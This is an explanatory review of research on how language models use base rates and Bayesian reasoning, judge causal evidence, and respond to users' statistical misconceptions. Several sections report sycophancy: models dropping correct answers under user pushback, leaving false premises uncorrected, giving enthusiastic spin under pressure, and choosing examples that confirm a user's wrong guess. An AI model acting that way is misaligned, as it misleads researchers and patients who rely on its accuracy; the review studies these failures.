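| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Of the 107 people who test positive, 8 have the disease, so someone who tests positive has a 7.5% chance of having it. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) use the same figures for breast cancer screening in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* and note that physicians often give the sensitivity, here 80%, as the answer, which is another example of the inverse-probability fallacy.

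The answer depends heavily on the base rate. If half of the 1,000 people had the disease, the same test would produce 400 true positives and 50 false ones, and a person who tested positive would have an 89% chance of having the disease.

Solving this problem takes two separate abilities. The first is combining the three percentages correctly when the question states them. The second is noticing that the base rate matters, and estimating it sensibly, when the question describes only a patient and a test result.

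### When the question states every number

Recent models rarely fail ordinary probability exercises. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave eight models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, 50 exercises from an Italian university textbook. They tested each model with step-by-step reasoning on and off. The average score was 96%, and nine of the 16 set-ups scored above 99%.

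The average fell to 59% on 20 problems where intuition tends to give a wrong answer. Reasoning made a much bigger difference on these than on the textbook exercises. The best set-up, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, scored 84%.

The researchers print the 20 problems with their answers in *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026). One has the same structure as a screening problem. A basket holds 54 red apples and 6 green ones. A blindfolded man who can tell the colours apart by touch with 85% accuracy picks an apple at random and says it is green. On average he would call 5.1 of the 6 green apples green, but also 8.1 of the 54 red ones. The chance that the apple is green is therefore 5.1 out of 13.2, or 39%. Someone who neglects the base rate will answer 85%. Most of the other problems have different traps, such as races between sequences of coin tosses,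 so the 59% does not measure how well models use base rates.

A model can also get a famous problem right from memory. To test this, Avena and colleagues compared well-known puzzles in their usual wording with versions that had the same structure but told a different story. The models were nearly perfect on almost all of the originals, but their scores fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised versions. The drop could understate how much the models rely on memory, because some of the stronger ones recognized the original puzzle anyway. It could also overstate that reliance if the new stories were harder to follow.

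Altering a puzzle so that its answer changes is a sharper test. In the well-known Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for the car behind one of them. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal an animal and offers a switch, which wins the car two times out of three. In the altered version, the contestant wants one particular sheep, and the host cannot tell it from the other sheep. The host opens a door with a sheep behind it, and it is the ordinary one. Consider 600 such games:

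- In 200, the contestant has picked the wanted sheep, so the host always reveals the ordinary one.
- In 200, the contestant has picked the ordinary sheep, so the host can only reveal the wanted one.
- In 200, the contestant has picked the car, so the host reveals the ordinary sheep in about 100 of them.

The ordinary sheep appears in 300 games, and in 200 of these the contestant has already chosen the right door. Staying is therefore better, but several models gave the classic answer, which is to switch.

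Other researchers have found the same weakness in puzzles that do not involve probability. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that eleven models were nearly perfect on 25 classic logic puzzles but did significantly worse than people on 149 altered versions. For *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), researchers removed the trick from riddles so that the literal answer was correct. In 49.7% of trials on average, nine models still answered as if there were a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually gave the literal answer, while each of the others answered as if there were a trick more than a third of the time.

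Failure rates on altered puzzles can be misleading if researchers choose the puzzles because models fail them. People who altered puzzles for *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) had instructions to edit a famous puzzle until its solution was trivial, check that large models still got it wrong, and try again if the models got it right. A collection built this way shows that the weakness exists, but its failure rate greatly exaggerates how often the weakness would matter.

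A model's answer of 7.5% to the screening problem is weak evidence that it takes base rates into account, because many textbooks and websites explain the problem. A better test would also include the version in which half of the people have the disease, where the answer is 89%. A model that had only learned that the answer is surprisingly low would get that version wrong.

### When the model has to supply the base rate

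A doctor's notes seldom state how common a disease is among similar patients. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with 553 American clinicians who had answered a survey in 2018 and 2019. Four of the five cases described a patient and asked for the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The fifth was a formal statistics question. The researchers ran each case through GPT-4 100 times and compared the answers with reference values from medical research.

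On the statistics question, the correct probability after a positive test was 2%. GPT-4's median answer was 2%, while the clinicians' was 95%. So even in 2023, a model could solve the kind of problem most doctors get wrong, as long as it was stated formally.

The cases that described patients were harder. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model*, later gave the same four cases to o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024 that reasons before it answers. The table shows median estimates before the test and after a positive result.

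| Case | Reference values | Clinicians | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42%, then 46–65% | 80%, then 95% | 72%, then 95% | 70%, then 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3%, then 3–9% | 5%, then 50% | 1.4%, then 8% | 0.3%, then 3% |
| Cardiac ischemia (poor blood supply to the heart) | 1–4%, then 2–11% | 10%, then 70% | 3%, then 69% | 5%, then 11% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1%, then 0–8% | 20%, then 80% | 26%, then 90% | 15%, then 90% |

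After a positive test, both GPT-4 and the clinicians greatly overestimated the probability of pneumonia, ischemia and urinary tract infection. These errors probably have different causes. For pneumonia, the estimates were already much too high before the test. For ischemia, GPT-4 started with a reasonable estimate of 3% but raised it to 69% after the positive result. This increased the odds of disease about 70-fold, from 1:32 to more than 2:1, while the reference values imply only a twofold or threefold increase. Either GPT-4 greatly overrated the test, or it ignored its own starting estimate once it saw the result. Only the second would be base-rate neglect, and we can't tell from these estimates which happened.

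In the urinary case, the question described an infection, but the patient only had bacteria in the urine without symptoms. Some clinicians noticed the error but GPT-4 missed it, so its 90% estimate probably resulted from the false premise rather than from neglect of the base rate.

GPT-4 did well on breast cancer, but its 8% estimate is also very close to the textbook screening problem's answer. Its starting estimate of 1.4% was nearer to the textbook's 1% than to the reference value. The model may have reproduced a familiar example instead of estimating this patient's risk.

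Rodman and colleagues report that in all five cases, GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the clinicians both before testing and after a negative result. This is partly because its answers varied less. Before the urine test, for example, GPT-4's median estimate was further from the truth than the clinicians' median, but its average error was smaller (26 percentage points against 32) because some clinicians guessed very high.

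The newer model did clearly better on ischemia, where its median estimate of 11% was at the top of the reference range. Its estimates imply that the positive test multiplied the odds by a little over two, which is about right. After a positive test, its estimates for pneumonia and the urinary case were as far off as GPT-4's, or nearly so. In the urinary case, its average error after a positive test was 78 percentage points, compared with 62 for the clinicians. That result does not fit Brodeur and colleagues' description of the model's performance as superhuman in all of their experiments, most of which tested diagnosis. Four patients are too few to show how well either model uses base rates in general.

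Telling a model what kind of patients to expect can change its diagnoses. Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 322 cases from a quiz for radiologists, which favours rare diseases. The researchers did not supply any base rates as numbers. They changed the description of the setting and counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the three that the model listed:

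| What the prompt said | Correct diagnosis among the three |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the setting | 64.9% |
| This is a quiz, in which rare diseases are more likely | 70.2% |
| The patient has come to a primary care clinic | 59.9% |

In one case, the patient had pelvic actinomycosis, a rare bacterial infection. Claude listed it only when the prompt mentioned a quiz. With the other two prompts, it suggested more common diagnoses, such as pelvic inflammatory disease.

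Common diseases are more likely in a primary care clinic, so a model that used base rates well would also have missed more of these rare ones. The lower score for primary care is therefore not a sign of bad reasoning. The results suggest that Claude adjusted its answers in the right direction, but they don't show that it adjusted them by the right amount. The benefit of mentioning the quiz was less clear when only the model's first choice was counted. That choice was correct in 60.2% of cases, compared with 57.8%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

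### Probabilities of words and probabilities of diseases

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors could use these probabilities to estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease. They turned the age, vital signs and laboratory results of each of 660 hospital patients into a paragraph and gave it to two models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B. Doctors had already established which patients had sepsis (43%), an irregular heartbeat (16%) or heart failure (11%).

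The researchers got probabilities from the model in two ways. In the first, they asked whether the patient had the disease and compared the probabilities the model gave to the answers "A" (yes) and "B" (no). In the second, they asked it to state a percentage. They then checked how often a patient with the disease received a higher number than a patient without it, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. It happened 49.9% of the time on average with the first method and 50.9% with the second, so neither helped to tell sick patients from healthy ones. The first method's probabilities also hardly varied, always falling between 0.323 and 0.337.

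The models did contain some useful information about the patients. When Gao and colleagues trained a conventional classifier on the numbers inside Mistral, it reached 71% for sepsis, almost as good as a classifier trained directly on the records. But both classifiers had learned from other patients in the same hospital how common each disease was there, and nobody gave the language models that information. The language models are also small or old by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence about today's models.

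The distinction itself does not depend on the model's age. A next-word probability describes which text is likely to follow, and a disease may be more common in text than in patients. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, studied how far text frequencies alone can go in answering 719 diagnosis questions from practice material for the American medical licensing exam. Their method has three steps:

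1. GPT-4o picks out five findings from the question, such as "double vision" or "drooping eyelid".
2. A program counts how often each possible diagnosis appears in a huge collection of training text, and how often it appears near each finding.
3. A simplified version of Bayes' rule combines the counts into a score for each diagnosis, and the highest score wins.

The base rate in this calculation is only how often people write about the disease. Still, the counting method answered 46.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.1% for OLMo 7B, a model trained on the same text. Random guessing would give 20%. In a second comparison, the counting method scored 44.5% using an imitation of the training text for Meta's older LLaMA 65B, and the model itself scored 47.0%.

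A good exam score therefore doesn't require any knowledge of how common diseases are among patients. But the results don't show that the models work by counting. The counting method and OLMo were both right on 24.8% of the questions, barely more than the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated. If OLMo had been doing much the same calculation, the two should have been right on the same questions far more often.

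### Judging other people's use of base rates

A model may use base rates in its own estimates but object when somebody else does. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with scenarios that Banaji and two colleagues had given to people in 2019.

In the first experiment, a man and a woman work at a hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then revised their estimate after learning that one of the two had recently performed surgery. They also estimated what share of doctors and nurses perform surgery. The researchers used these answers to calculate what each model's revised estimate should have been under Bayes' rule. The models' actual revised estimates were close to the calculated ones, as people's had been. Before learning about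 the surgery, GPT-4o typically put the chance that the man was the doctor at 73%, and Claude put it at 67%.

The main experiment put both tasks into one conversation and used 840 conversations per model. Each model first solved a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant. After some unrelated questions, it read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and that a "Person X" had said the man was more likely to be a doctor. It then rated this statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness. People's median ratings were 3 or 4, slightly negative or neutral. GPT-4o's were 2 on all four scales, and Claude's were 1.

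Whether Person X is right depends on whether nurses ever perform surgery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hospitals employ 1,000 men, of whom 600 are doctors and 400 are nurses, and 1,000 women, of whom 200 are doctors and 800 are nurses. If 30% of doctors and 1% of nurses have performed surgery, the people who have done so are 180 male doctors, 4 male nurses, 60 female doctors and 8 female nurses. A man who has performed surgery then has a 98% chance of being a doctor, compared with 88% for a woman, so Person X is right. If no nurse ever performs surgery, both probabilities are 100% and Person X is wrong.

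The models' answers fit the second view. In at least 99% of the first experiment's conversations, they estimated the share of nurses who perform surgery as exactly zero. When Claude gave these shares before its other estimates, it gave a 100% probability in all 210 conversations, whether the surgeon was a man or a woman. So "equally likely" followed from the models' own numbers, and their low ratings for accuracy were less hypocritical than the paper's title suggests.

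This defence is weaker for some of the other occupations that Vitali and Banaji tried. Plenty of people who have carved a pig are not butchers, so the share of men among butchers should still matter once we know that someone has carved one. Yet both models' answers condemned Person X for saying that a man who had carved a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman who had. The answers were about as harsh as in the doctor case, while people's were milder. An objection to statements about men and women seems to explain this better than a calculation does.

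If so, a model might "correct" a user who is right. Suppose a user writes that a disease is much rarer in women than in men, so a positive test is more likely to be a false alarm in a woman. That is true if the test works equally well for both sexes. A model that reacts to the comparison between the sexes might call it a stereotype and persuade the user to drop a sound argument. Vitali and Banaji did not test medical statements, and a model may well accept them more readily than claims about jobs. Still, their results are a reason to test models on correct uses of base rates as well as on base-rate neglect.

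### Comparison groups

The question of how common something is also arises for causes. If 60 people recover after taking a remedy, this means little until one knows how many people recover without it. Psychologists use the term contingency for the difference between the two rates:

contingency = rate of the outcome with the supposed cause − rate without it

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Recovery rate |
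|---|---|---|---|
| Took the remedy | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Did not take it | 15 | 5 | 75% |

Here the contingency is zero, so the data are no evidence that the remedy works. People often think it does, because the 60 who took it and recovered make up the largest group in the table. Even a contingency well above zero would not prove that the remedy works unless the people who took it and those who didn't were otherwise alike.

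*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000 sets of invented patient records in which recovery was equally likely with or without treatment (zero contingency). Each set listed 20 to 100 patients, whether each had taken a treatment, and whether each had recovered. Some treatments had made-up names, and others were real, such as acupuncture or paracetamol. Three models rated how effective the treatment was from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). A 2025 paper with the same main title (Carro, Mester and colleagues) added a run that repeated each set ten times.

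| Model | Average rating, 2024 | Answers of 0, 2024 | Average rating, 2025 | Answers of 0, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 75 | 0% | 76 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43 | 12.1% | 41 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34 | 28.5% | 33 | 20.5% |

The two papers are not independent evidence. The later one also reports a run at the models' default settings, and the averages from that run match the 2024 figures to two decimal places.

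The researchers count every rating above 0 as an illusion of causality, which is too strict. In the example the 2025 paper prints in full, 13 of 26 treated patients recovered, as did 3 of 6 untreated ones. With only six untreated patients, the treatment could easily have an effect that the data do not show. Answering "not effective" would treat a lack of evidence as proof of no effect. A model also has good reason to think that paracetamol reduces fever, whatever these records show.

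These objections do not justify an average rating of 75. The models rated made-up treatments at least as highly as real ones, so knowledge of real medicines does not explain the ratings. Half of the treated patients in the example recovered, and 50 was the median rating of both Claude and Gemini, the two lower-scoring models. They may have reported the recovery rate among treated patients and ignored everyone else. Comparing the ratings with the recovery rates across all 1,000 sets would show whether they did. A simpler possible explanation is that the models were unsure and picked the middle of the scale, which the prompt described as "quite effective".

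The prompt also told the models to reply with only a number, so they could not work through the question before answering. The one-letter answers in McShane and colleagues' test had the same limitation. A current model that first counts the patients in each group could do much better.

The 2024 paper included a more natural task, in which the models wrote news headlines for 1,000 research summaries about absurd correlations, such as one between a first name and a company's share price. When the models wrote as journalists, 35.4% of GPT-4o Mini's headlines claimed or suggested a cause, as did 28.9% of Gemini's and 17.5% of Claude's. An earlier study had found such exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people. GPT-4o Mini was no more careful when a summary stated that correlation does not imply causation.

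Carro and colleagues suggest repeating the patient records task with step-by-step reasoning and with treatments that work. If none of the treatments work, a model can get a perfect score by rating everything 0.

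## Do models correct a user whose question assumes an error?

A researcher writes to a chat assistant: "My trial gave p = 0.03, so the drug has a 97% chance of working. How do I put that in the abstract?" The question is about wording, but it assumes the inverse-probability fallacy. The assistant could reply in three ways:

- It repeats the error: "The drug has a 97% probability of being effective (p = 0.03)."
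- It silently rewords it: "Patients recovered better on the drug than on the placebo (p = 0.03)."
- It corrects the error and then helps. It explains that a p-value doesn't give the chance that a drug works, then offers the reworded sentence and suggests adding the size of the difference and its confidence interval.

If the assistant repeats the error, the researcher gets a false claim ready to publish and may take the reply as confirmation. If it rewords the sentence correctly without mentioning the error, anyone who checks only the abstract will find nothing wrong. But unless the assistant points out the error, the researcher has no reason to stop believing the 97% figure and may put it back or tell it to a patient.

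### Direct and indirect corrections

Models often correct users so gently that the users may not notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models on false statements about academic subjects in five languages. Some prompts asked whether the statement was true. In others, a student mentioned it while asking for search terms, or a professor mentioned it while asking for papers. The models objected in 65.3% of their replies to the students and professors, generally less often than when the prompt asked about the statement directly. They also objected less to a statement attributed to a textbook than to one attributed to a friend. This is a problem for statistics, because many textbooks define significance wrongly.

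In 29.4% of the replies to students and professors, the models mixed objections with praise or agreement. These replies averaged 46.7 lines, and the objection usually took up two or three of them.

The researchers then asked 300 people to rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply. Among English and German speakers, only replies that explicitly called the statement wrong reliably lowered the ratings. Even after those replies, English speakers rated just 46.7% of the statements as inaccurate, compared with 28.7% after an indirect objection. Among Chinese speakers, ratings fell significantly only after replies that first agreed and then objected indirectly.

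The study had about 25 people for each combination of three languages and four kinds of reply, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of indirect wording. Silent rewording gives the reader even less indication of the error than an indirect objection does, so it probably changes fewer minds.

### Errors inside the question

No published study seems to have put the false statements from concept inventories into users' questions, so the evidence on whether models would correct them is indirect and comes from studies of other subjects. Those studies cover three pressures on a model: a question that assumes something false, a user who objects to a correct answer, and a user who visibly hopes for good news.

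The closest analogy is a probability test in which Avena and colleagues repeated their 20 counterintuitive problems with a wrong answer added as the user's own opinion. They chose answers that people typically give when intuition misleads them. The table shows the average fall in the models' scores, relative to their scores without the opinion.

| What the user added | Relative fall in score |
|---|---|
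| A wrong answer | 11% |
| The same answer with a fallacious argument written by the researchers | 7% |
| A wrong answer and argument that another model had produced | 34% |

A 34% relative drop from the original average of 59% would leave a score of about 39%. Every model lost accuracy, and step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection. The large effect of another model's argument matters in practice because people can paste one assistant's answer into another to check it. However, a lower score doesn't show that the models adopted the user's answer, since they may have made other mistakes.

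A different test uses mathematical problems that contradict themselves, so the right response is to say that no solution exists. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, generated such problems automatically. GPT-5.2, set to a high level of reasoning, went along with the contradiction in 36.03% of cases. Excluding tasks beyond its ability raised the figure to 70.24%. The higher figure measures sycophancy better, because a model that can't solve this kind of problem may miss the contradiction.

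The same study found that training on human feedback increased the sycophancy. This suggests that post-training can strengthen some errors, though the evidence is from mathematics. *BrokenMath* (2025), which asks models to prove false theorems, also found that models sometimes accept a faulty statement on a problem they can solve, and that they do so more often on harder problems.

In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues collected 585 questions in which a cancer patient assumes something false. None of the models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, corrected the false assumption more than 43% of the time. The researchers built the collection to expose failures, so ordinary patients' questions would probably cause fewer. Still, physicians had already noticed the problem in models' replies to real patients. Those replies were generally accurate, but they often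 left the patient's false assumption uncorrected.

Telling a model to watch for false assumptions can make it see them where there are none. With an optimized warning in the prompt, accuracy on the 585 questions rose to as much as 80%. But the models also reported false assumptions in 41% of 150 questions that had none, and their scores on other medical tests fell by a tenth. A statistical assistant with a similar warning might wrongly correct a user who says that a 95% confidence interval excluding zero goes with a p-value below 0.05, which is true.

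Newer models may be better at correcting users' errors. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports on BullshitBench, a collection of questions that make no sense. Until the third quarter of 2025, models from every company accepted the nonsense at least half of the time. Late that year, new Claude models began to reject it in more than 70% of cases. But textbooks seldom present nonsense as fact, while they often present some form of the 97% reading of p = 0.03 as fact, so a model that rejects nonsense could still accept that misreading.

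### Objections to a correct answer

Suppose the model does correct the researcher, who replies, "No, I'm sure that's what it means." The model now has to stand by its correct answer despite an objection that contains no new evidence.

Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, tested this with 500 algebra questions and 500 medical ones. They put each question to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right and for the right answer if it had been wrong. Their objections ranged from a plain denial to an invented citation with an abstract.

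The study reports sycophancy in 58.19% of cases, but this includes the 43.52% in which a model moved from a wrong answer to the right one, and accepting a correct argument is hardly a fault. Models made the harmful change, from right to wrong, in 14.66% of cases. The study's counts work out to harmful changes in 5.8% of replies in mathematics and 27.5% in medicine.

Those percentages understate how often the models changed correct answers to wrong ones, because the totals include answers that were wrong from the start. In mathematics, 531 of about 9,100 replies went from right to wrong and 4,853 went from wrong to right. That leaves at most about 4,250 replies that could have followed a correct first answer, so the models changed at least 12% of their correct answers to wrong ones. In medicine, the same calculation gives at least 39%. Both figures depend on classifications by GPT-4o, which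 the researchers checked against only 20 human classifications in each subject.

Invented citations led models to change the most answers from right to wrong. A user who cites a textbook for the wrong definition of a p-value would put similar pressure on a model, and the textbook could really contain that definition.

Recent models hold simple facts much better. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, let eight models answer a question and then had the user push a particular answer three times. With reasoning switched off, the models ended up adopting it at very different rates:

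| Kind of question | Ended with the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Simple facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Quantities that nobody can know | 8.0% |
| Logic puzzles where refuting the user takes 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

On the hard puzzles, the models gave in 35.5% of the time when they couldn't solve the problem and 3.5% of the time when they could, so most of them were not giving up an answer they could defend. Yang and colleagues call it "deference" when a model gives in on a problem it can't solve, and a "flip" when it gives in on one it can.

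The definition of a p-value resembles a simple fact, so current models should rarely abandon it when a user disagrees. More models might defer to the user on a claim such as "if I reject the null hypothesis, I know the probability that I'm wrong", because it takes several steps to refute. The 97% is a little like an unknowable quantity, since p = 0.03 alone doesn't determine the right figure. On questions about unknowable quantities, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5-397B never adopted the user's number, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 35.6% of cases.

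Yang and colleagues also ran two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with maximum reasoning. Neither then adopted a wrong answer on any puzzle or equation for which it returned a full set of replies. Avena and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning gave no clear protection. The difference may be because they used only medium reasoning effort and put the user's opinion in the question itself, before the model had reached its own answer. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), reasoning usually reduced sycophancy but sometimes led a model to adopt a biased answer that it had avoided without reasoning.

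The evidence is also mixed on whether an appeal to authority helps a user persuade a model. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, models yielded more to claims presented as an expert's than to the user's own opinion. In Yang and colleagues' test, fallacious arguments, including appeals to authority, worked slightly less well than plain repetition. When models ended up conceding in that test, 84% of the time they had first done so right after the user's first objection.

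Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, tests whether the feedback steps common in AI agents make models more sycophantic. Six models from 2024 and 2025 judged whether hotel reviews were fake, using a set of 200 in which half were. When asked "Are you sure?", the models changed between 4% and 11% of their verdicts. When the user said the verdict was wrong, they changed between 15% and 34%, and most of those changes were from right to wrong.

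The paper's figures conflict, so it is unclear how much accuracy fell. On average, 19.4% of verdicts went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which should lower accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, but the paper reports a fall of only 6.3 points. The task is also so hard that people do little better than chance, so the models had weak grounds for insisting on their verdicts. The test used extra turns of conversation rather than real agents, so it provides little evidence about agents that run a whole analysis.

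### When it is rational to yield

A model that changes its answer after hearing an opinion isn't always being sycophantic. If a doctor who ran the trial says that the drug seems to work, that is some evidence that it does. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to measure only the excess. They ask a model for a probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with an opinion from a named third person, and with the same opinion from the user. The third person's opinion serves as the control:

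excess = log odds with the user's opinion − log odds with the third person's opinion

Log odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the model's stated probability, not a p-value. For example, a model might put the chance that a drug works at 60% when the prompt includes no opinion, 65% when it includes "Maria believes it works", and 75% when it includes "I believe it works". The log odds are then 0.41, 0.62 and 1.10. Of the total rise of 0.69, 0.21 would occur whoever held the belief, and the remaining 0.48 is the excess that occurs when the user holds it.

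Atwell and colleagues applied this to predictions about how conversations would end and to judgements of morality and manners. The table's last column shows how much each model's average excess would change a probability of 50%.

| Model | Shift for a third person | Excess for the user | The excess turns 50% into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 52% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 52% |
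| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 | 76% |

For GPT-4o Mini, most of the shift in probability that other tests might count as sycophancy also occurred when a third person, rather than the user, held the opinion. The shift may still be irrational, because a model can give too much weight to everybody's opinion. Atwell and colleagues therefore also compare the final probability with the one that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own estimates. When a model has reacted too weakly to the evidence, a sycophantic shift sometimes brings the two closer, though the model is deferring to the user rather than weighing the evidence better.

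Giving a user's opinion more weight than that of a stranger called Maria may also be partly reasonable, since users often know more about their own question. How reasonable it is depends on the subject. A researcher's belief that the drug works may rest on knowledge of the patients or earlier trials, but the same researcher's belief about what a p-value means is hardly evidence, because the definition is settled. A model could sensibly raise its estimate that the drug works and still reject the 97% figure.

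### Hoping for good news

The researcher with p = 0.03 plainly hopes the drug works. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) tested how such hopes affect a model's report of statistical results. They wrote summaries of four invented studies that compared two ways of prompting a model. One study had a real effect, and one had an apparent effect that was due to response length. The other two found no significant effect, one with 120 observations and one with only 24.

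They combined each summary with four instructions: describe the results neutrally, be completely honest, search for any positive signal, or look only for faults. None of the instructions called for a false statement. They ran each combination 30 times, for 480 reports. A second model, which had the correct interpretation, judged whether each report changed the facts and whether it changed the tone. The paper names neither model. Each table cell gives the percentage of reports with changed facts, then the percentage with a changed tone.

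| Study | Neutral | Honest | Search for positive signals | Look only for faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 3 / 47 | 97 / 100 |
| Effect explained by length | 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 13 | 0 / 83 |
| No significant effect, large study | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 90 | 7 / 100 |
| No significant effect, small study | 3 / 3 | 13 / 7 | 100 / 97 | 70 / 100 |

Balani and Panda conclude that factual errors are concentrated in two cells, with error rates of 97% and 100%. This omits the 70% error rate for the small study when the model looked only for faults. The small study was the most easily misreported of the four, with four wrong reports out of 30 even when the model was asked to be honest.

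The 100% is surprising because most of these errors went against the user's wish. When asked to find good news in the small study, the model usually declined to claim an effect and noted the small sample. But it then called the result a clean or credible null, a common misreading of "not significant" as "no effect". Across all 480 reports, the judge found only five that presented a result more positively than the data allowed.

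When told to look only for faults, the model cast doubt on the real effect by citing the sample size or the suspicious similarity of the results across tasks. Part of the 97% may therefore reflect the model following this instruction rather than misreading the data. The model never misreported the effect that length explained, perhaps because the data explicitly showed the failed check for every group of tasks.

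The rates are less reliable than they look because each row comes from repeated runs of one summary, not from different studies. The judge should also have marked "tone only" when a report reached essentially the right conclusion, but it gave nearly every report in the 100% cell both labels. The tone figures are therefore easiest to trust where the facts stayed the same, as with the 90% for the large study.

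These results suggest that if the researcher with p = 0.03 wants good news, a model is more likely to respond with enthusiastic wording than with a false number. But no prompt in the experiment contained a false claim such as the 97%. Adding one to the same summaries would show whether a user's false claim and wish for good news reinforce each other.

### How agreeable replies affect users

A model can strengthen a misconception without stating anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains this as a sampling problem. A user tells the model a hypothesis, and the model replies with examples that fit it. The user treats these examples as independent evidence and becomes more confident, although the model chose them because of the hypothesis.

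In one experiment, 557 people had to discover a rule about three numbers by talking to GPT-5.1. Everyone started with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people first guess something narrower, such as even numbers that rise by two. If a model answers with 8-10-12, its example fits both rules.

Such an example would mislead even a perfectly rational user who assumed, wrongly, that the model had picked it at random from the sequences the true rule allows. Even numbers up to 20 can form 1,000 sequences of three, but only eight of these rise by two. A random pick would therefore be 125 times as likely to produce 8-10-12 under the narrow rule as under the broad one, and the user would have good reason to favour the narrow rule.

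Each person saw three sequences, including the first, and rated their confidence in their current guess from 0 to 100 after each one.

| How GPT-5.1 chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

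A fifth group, who used a model instructed to be agreeable, found the rule 11.8% of the time. The ordinary model was thus no more helpful than one instructed to confirm the user's guess. Users of the ordinary model also became slightly more confident, though few of them were right.

Something similar could happen with p-values. A user who thinks that significant results are almost always true might ask for examples and receive a list of famous drugs whose trials had significant results. Every example could be accurate, but the list would leave out the significant results that later trials failed to confirm.

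People using GPT-5.1 did worse than people who saw random examples, but nobody in the experiment worked without an assistant, so it doesn't show that people do worse with GPT-5.1 than alone. Changes in confidence are harder to compare because 16.1% of the random group left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the model confirmed. The ordinary model's choice of examples probably did hinder people, given the large difference in discovery, but people have less at stake in a number puzzle than in a belief they have published.

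## What errors enter research and teaching through models?

When a researcher gives a data set to an AI agent, the agent decides what to measure and which test to run, may try many analyses before settling on one, and then describes the result. Each of these steps can mislead readers, even if every calculation is correct.

Researchers are quickly adopting such agents. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed quantitative social scientists who regularly used coding agents rose from 20% in March to 40% in October. The company gave 400 randomly chosen researchers access to its agent, Claude Code. They were more likely than a control group to use AI for analysis (42% against 35%) and for checking whether a result depends on particular choices (39% against 28%). After six months they had started 14% more empirical projects but had not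 submitted or posted more papers.

### Choosing what to measure

Researchers can usually analyze the same question in more than one way. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock-market data and the same six hypotheses about how trading had changed between 2015 and 2024. The agents chose different measures, with some measuring trading volume in dollars and others in shares. When prices rise, dollar volume can increase even if people trade slightly fewer shares.

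Neither choice is wrong, but it is a mistake to think that a confidence interval covers this kind of uncertainty. The interval reflects how much the estimate would vary between samples under one analysis, not how much it would vary between analysts.

In principle, the researcher makes these choices and the agent only carries them out. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to test whether this holds in practice. Each specialist analysed a data set with a coding agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. The specialists did not know that, for four decisions along the way, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour.

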